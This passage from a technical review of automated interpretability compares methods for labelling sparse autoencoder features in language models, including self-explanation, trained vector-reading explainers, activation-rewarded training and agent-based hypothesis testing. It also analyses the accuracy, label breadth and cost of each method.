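To find a good strength automatically, Kharlapenko and colleagues combined two measurements. One was the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's state at the end of the prompt, which indicates whether the model has picked up the feature. This kept rising even after the definitions had become generic. The other was entropy, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which often dipped at a useful strength and rose again as the definitions became generic. After rescaling both, they ranked the definitions by:

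α × similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

They compared the results with Neuronpedia's labels, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few of the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Llama 70B rated the two as agreeing about half the time. They then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand, using both a lenient and a strict standard.

| Who was right (100 features) | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
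| Only self-explanation | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label | 9 | 21 |
| Both | 35 | 39 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

They used two standards to handle features like one that activates strongly on "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The Neuronpedia label named the word, while self-explanation described its broader meaning. Self-explanation was therefore much more accurate than the Neuronpedia labels if a broader meaning counted as correct, and about equally accurate if it didn't. As with the "buffer" feature, the better label depends on how much weak activations matter.

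Self-explanation also works poorly for features that respond to spelling. For a feature active on words beginning with "Char", the model wrote definitions about gifts (apparently from "charity") and pleasant things ("charming"). Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it sometimes recovered the letters. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that researchers read the labels from both self-explanation and exemplars, since the two methods make different mistakes. They don't claim that self-explanation is better.

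### Training a model to read vectors

*SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, trains the model for this task instead of relying on an ability it may not have. The explainers are Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. Each reads a fixed prompt, and the feature's direction *v* is added to the numbers *h* at the last four tokens:

*h*′ = *h* + α*n* × *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

Here *n* is the average length of *h* over those tokens, so α sets the size of the insertion relative to *h*. Training changes only the layers after the insertion and teaches the model to produce a known label for each vector.

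The known labels came from Neuronpedia, and many were poor. The researchers inspected 200 random features from one layer of the 27B model. For 155 of them (77.5%), the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, or 11.5% of the whole sample.

A judge model, Qwen3 30B, therefore filtered the labels. It read each label alongside up to 12 strongly activating passages and scored from 1 to 5 how specific the label was and how consistent the passages were. A label entered the training set only if both scores were at least 4 and it fit at least 87.5% of the passages in the final check. The rubric assigns a 3 to moderately broad labels, so these were excluded too.

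However, the judge received no inactive passages, so it had the same difficulty as an explainer model given only exemplars. The filter is probably better at removing empty phrases than clear categories that are too broad.

Qwen3 30B also graded the finished explainer by comparing its labels with Neuronpedia's for features outside the training set. Labels from the best version, a 27B model trained on 48,000 labels, matched 52.3% of the Neuronpedia labels that met the training standard and 56.1% of those that met a stricter one. Before training, the same model's labels matched less than 2% of either group. In a third group, drawn from the start of the dictionary, agreement reached 80.5%.

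These scores contain almost no information about breadth, because the judge had to count two labels as agreeing if one was a subset of the other. For example, "financial terms" would agree with "central-bank decisions on interest rates". When an experiment added a request for "a specific label" to the prompt, agreement stayed at 52.2% for the first group and fell slightly for the other two. We can't conclude much from this, because labels could have become much narrower without changing the score.

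Insertion strength mattered less than it did for self-explanation. Agreement in the first group was 18.9% at α = 0.01 but stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% for α from 0.1 to 1. The researchers trained a separate explainer at each strength, so each could learn to handle the strength it would receive.

Some published pairs of labels do differ in breadth:

| Word in the strongest passages | Neuronpedia label | Label read from the vector |
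|---|---|---|
| "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| "nasty" | describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty |
| "sometimes" | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
| "lively" | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |

In the first three pairs, the Neuronpedia label names a category and the trained explainer names the word. The fourth vector label may be too narrow, since "lively" also described debates and music in the passages. The researchers selected these cases, and their evidence comes only from the passages with the strongest activations. If the "forever" feature is weakly active on synonyms, as the "compile" feature was, the broader label may be better than it looks.

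Mixed features could be a particular problem for this method. When the researchers inserted two vectors at once, the explainer tended to merge their meanings into one idea. For example, "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" became "love of coffee". If a single feature were active on enthusiasm and, separately, on coffee, the label "love of coffee" would miss most of the passages that activate it. The researchers did not test features known to be mixed. They also limited labels to 15 tokens, which leaves little room for a list of meanings or exceptions.

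### Summarising descriptions of activations

A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 turned internal activations into labels in a different way, using a natural-language autoencoder, an Anthropic system that describes a model's activations in words. The experimenter took the five strongest passages for each of 40 features in Gemma 3 27B and cut each passage off at the token that activated the feature most. The autoencoder described the model's activations at that token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the five descriptions into a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote an ordinary label from the same five passages.

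Both sets of labels scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. For one feature, the three passages that activated it most strongly were about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods. The ordinary label named Redbubble and common function words, while the label from the descriptions was about product listings and selling guides. This broader label also fit the fourth passage, from a site that seemed to sell honey, but neither label fit later passages about a software fix and an Indian bandit.

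The result is weak evidence about whether descriptions are better evidence than passages, because the ordinary labels did just as badly. The features may partly explain the low scores. They came from the same model and the same family of dictionaries as the 200 features inspected for *SAEVerbalizer*, though from a later layer. If about three-quarters of them also lacked a coherent pattern, no label could have scored well on most of the sample. In addition, the test passages were the sixth to fifteenth strongest, so a label that described only the top five would miss many of them.

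### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

None of these methods checks a label against the feature before accepting it. *SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, builds that check into training:

1. The explainer model receives the feature's vector at a placeholder token in a fixed prompt, scaled to match the numbers already there.
2. It learns the basic task from Neuronpedia's default labels for between 10,000 and 40,000 features, depending on the model and layer.
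3. For each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features, it writes six candidate labels.
4. Another language model writes four short passages from each candidate. The researchers run these through the model under study, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation in any of the four.
5. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so it is often a plausible near miss.
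6. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that works from such pairs, makes the preferred label more likely relative to the rejected one.

The improved explainer then writes new candidates, and the last four steps repeat for a second round. The researchers leave out a feature if none of its candidates activates it strongly enough or if all six get nearly the same reward.

The main test is generative accuracy. A model writes ten sentences from a label, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half the highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia. The table shows the percentage of successes for 300 new features per layer. The first three columns show results for Neuronpedia labels written by different explainer models.

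| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini (default) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

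The trained explainer scored highest in every row, averaging 49%, against 43% for Claude, 41% for GPT-5 and 27% for the default. Most of its lead over the default could therefore be due to a stronger explainer model, assuming that Neuronpedia's other settings were similar. In Paulo and colleagues' detection and fuzzing tests, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better overall than Llama 3.1 70B. One possible reason is that a vague label can be enough for a scorer model to recognise an active passage, but writing new passages requires a more specific one.

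The lead over the stronger models is less certain in some rows. For layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports a gain of 5.9 points over GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7. But that calculation uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, while the main results list 54.5%, which would reduce the gain to 3.9 points.

### From web development to Dart

The clearest example in *SAEExplainer* is a feature from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's default label for the feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A passage written from that label, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of 0. The trained explainer's label included the Dart programming language, its core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit and some specific programming concepts, and a passage written from it produced an activation of 135.54.

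The default label is too broad, since ordinary web development text left the feature inactive. It is less clear whether the new label has the right breadth. The new passage exceeded the highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.59, by packing nearly all of the label's terms into one sentence. A shorter label, "Dart code", might have covered more of the text that activates the feature while producing less extreme passages.

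Labels for another feature changed over the course of training:

| Stage | Gist of the label | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from Neuronpedia | Naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| After the first round | Shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 80% |
| After the second round | Shipbuilding and commissioning, especially Royal Navy ships, including cancellations and fates | 100% |

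A narrower label can still describe the wrong thing. One feature started with the label "HTML tags and their attributes". The first round narrowed this to an opening tag for a table footnote, but the label still scored 0%. The second round changed it to superscript tags, which scored 100%.

The new labels also distinguish features better. For 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had labels among the 10% most similar in meaning. If labels were unrelated to directions, about 10% of these pairs would. The share was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's. The default labels therefore did worse than unrelated labels would, as we would expect if many of them use phrases like "technical terms".

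A test with people gives better evidence about overly broad labels because it used near misses. For each of 50 features, three people used a label to choose between a passage that strongly activated the feature and a similar passage that didn't activate it at all. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. They averaged 31.0 with the default labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with the trained explainer's. The three-feature difference between the last two is too small to establish that the trained explainer beats Claude.

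### Why the reward favours narrow labels

The reward in *SAEExplainer* is the maximum activation over four passages, so a label loses nothing for failing to mention other text that activates the feature. Suppose again that passages about Federal Reserve rate rises activate the central-bank feature most strongly. Every passage written from "Federal Reserve rate rises" would be of that kind. If passages written from the central-bank label were like random draws from the 22 that fit it, the chance that at least one of four would be about a Federal Reserve rate rise is:

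1 − (14 ÷ 22)⁴ ≈ 84%

In those cases the two labels would get about the same reward, with any difference due to random variation. In the other 16%, the Federal Reserve label would get a higher reward, although it misses 12 of the 20 active passages.

Taking the maximum also means that the reward penalizes moderately broad labels only lightly. If half of the passages written from a label activate the feature, at least one of four passages will activate it 94% of the time. For "financial terms", with a precision of 5%, the figure is only 19%. The reward can therefore identify labels that are far too broad, like the web development label, but it is much less sensitive to a label that covers twice as much text as it should.

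The paper's experiments show signs of this trade-off. When the number of candidates increased from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers attribute this to a preference for candidates with high activations, which narrows a label's meaning.

The other tests don't correct for the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues object to tests that use passages written from the label, and their objection applies to generative accuracy too. Another test compares activating sentences with sentences that should not activate the feature, but its prompt asks for the second group to be "completely unrelated" to the label. A label about the Royal Navy would score just as well on either test if the feature also responded to American ships. Sampling real passages from the feature's whole range of activations would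 show whether it did.

### Testing hypotheses with an agent

An agent can test a label at the time of writing, without any special training. In *SAGE*, from November 2025, GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest passages and writes four hypotheses about what activates it. At least one has to concern text that should *not* activate the feature. GPT-5 then writes a sentence to test each hypothesis, runs it through the model under study and receives the activation. Each result leads to one of four decisions:

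- Accept the hypothesis if the activation matches the prediction.
- Reject it if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it if the match is partial.
- Keep it but write a different test if the result contradicts the prediction.

The cycle continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a round limit. GPT-5 then combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label, which can list several meanings.

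Testing labels on new sentences lets an explainer create the near misses that a contrast set often lacks. For one feature of Qwen3 4B, Neuronpedia's label described negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in computer code, the agent tried a sentence about a lock on a door. The feature stayed inactive, so the final label explicitly excludes everyday uses of "lock". Ma and colleagues' tree-based explainer also refines its labels in steps, but tests on new sentences can distinguish between two hypotheses that fit all the exemplars equally well.

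*SAGE* compared its method with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features from three models, giving both the same exemplars and the same explainer model, GPT-5. Averaged over all layers, generative accuracy was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for SAGE. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between the activations a model predicts from the label and the real ones, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. This second gain suggests that SAGE's labels were not just narrower, because the test passages came from the high, medium and low parts of the feature's range, and labels that were only narrower should have done worse on the weaker passages.

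However, the whole gain can't be attributed to testing, because the agent was also instructed to write specific hypotheses and allowed a longer final label. Its prompt gives "English -tion suffixes" as better than "English words". No version of the experiment kept these instructions and removed the tests. With only ten features per layer, the results for individual layers are also uncertain.

The multi-agent system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) starts with a one-shot label and revises it in a loop. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that should not, and measures the activations. It then orders the hypotheses by their average rank across seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference in activation between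 the two groups. The weakest measure guides the next revision. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the label is too broad.

One feature of a Gemma 2 model had a one-shot label about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the passages were in informal French. Passages written from the original label activated the feature no more than their controls did, while those written from the best revision differed from their controls by 2.5 standard deviations. The revised label still mentions technology and troubleshooting, so it may be too narrow if the feature responds to informal French on any subject.

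Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because up to four revisions competed with a single one-shot label. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The table shows how often each label won in the largest run with each explainer model.

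| Explainer model | One-shot | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (60 features) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (200) | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (1,500) | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude and Gemini, the wins were spread almost evenly, as they would be if the order were random. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won about twice as often as any single revision. The loop clearly helped with some features, but these results don't show that it improves labels on average. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the final revision would be more informative.

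The ranking may also overrate vague labels. As the appendix defines the fuzzing score, the agent marks random tokens in an active passage, and the label gains a point whenever a language model agrees that those tokens caused the activation. A label that could apply to any word would receive the maximum score, whereas standard fuzzing would penalise it.

For another feature, broad labels ranked highest. "Coding snippets and equations" came first, and the one-shot label, about medical research terms, came second. Four more detailed revisions, mostly about pharmacology and geometry, ranked below both. The agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing labels instead of choosing one.

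Agents don't always improve scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent only matched Delphi's labels, and neither *SAGE* nor Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report the average detection scores needed for a direct comparison.

### What the extra work costs

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of their loop on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini:

| | One-shot label | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 13 |
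| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Cost per feature | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

At these prices, labelling a million features would cost about $200 in one shot, the same as Paulo and colleagues' estimate, and about $6,100 with revisions. For GPT-5.4, a stronger model, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project $0.12 per feature, or about $124,000 for a million. This may be an underestimate, because the same method projects only about a third of the cost they measured for GPT-4o mini. The agent in *SAGE* uses around 26,500 tokens in each round of testing, more than the other loop uses for a whole feature.

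Vector-reading explainers, by contrast, take a lot of computation to train, but each label then needs only one short prompt and no corpus. The largest training runs for *SAEVerbalizer* took about two hours on four A100 graphics processors. For *SAEExplainer*, training an explainer for an 8B or 9B model took roughly nine to eleven hours on one A100, most of it spent generating and testing candidate labels. Both also need thousands of existing labels, which someone must first produce from exemplars.

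Training an explainer is more useful when more features remain to be labelled. For Gemma 2 9B, *SAEExplainer* used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in each dictionary for training, leaving fewer than 1,400 that the explainer had not seen. The explainer in *SAEVerbalizer* learned from 48,000 features in a dictionary of 262,000, and it worked without further training on another dictionary of 65,000 features for the same layer. On that second dictionary, its agreement with Neuronpedia's labels was between 56.5% and 65.9%, by the same measure that ignores breadth.
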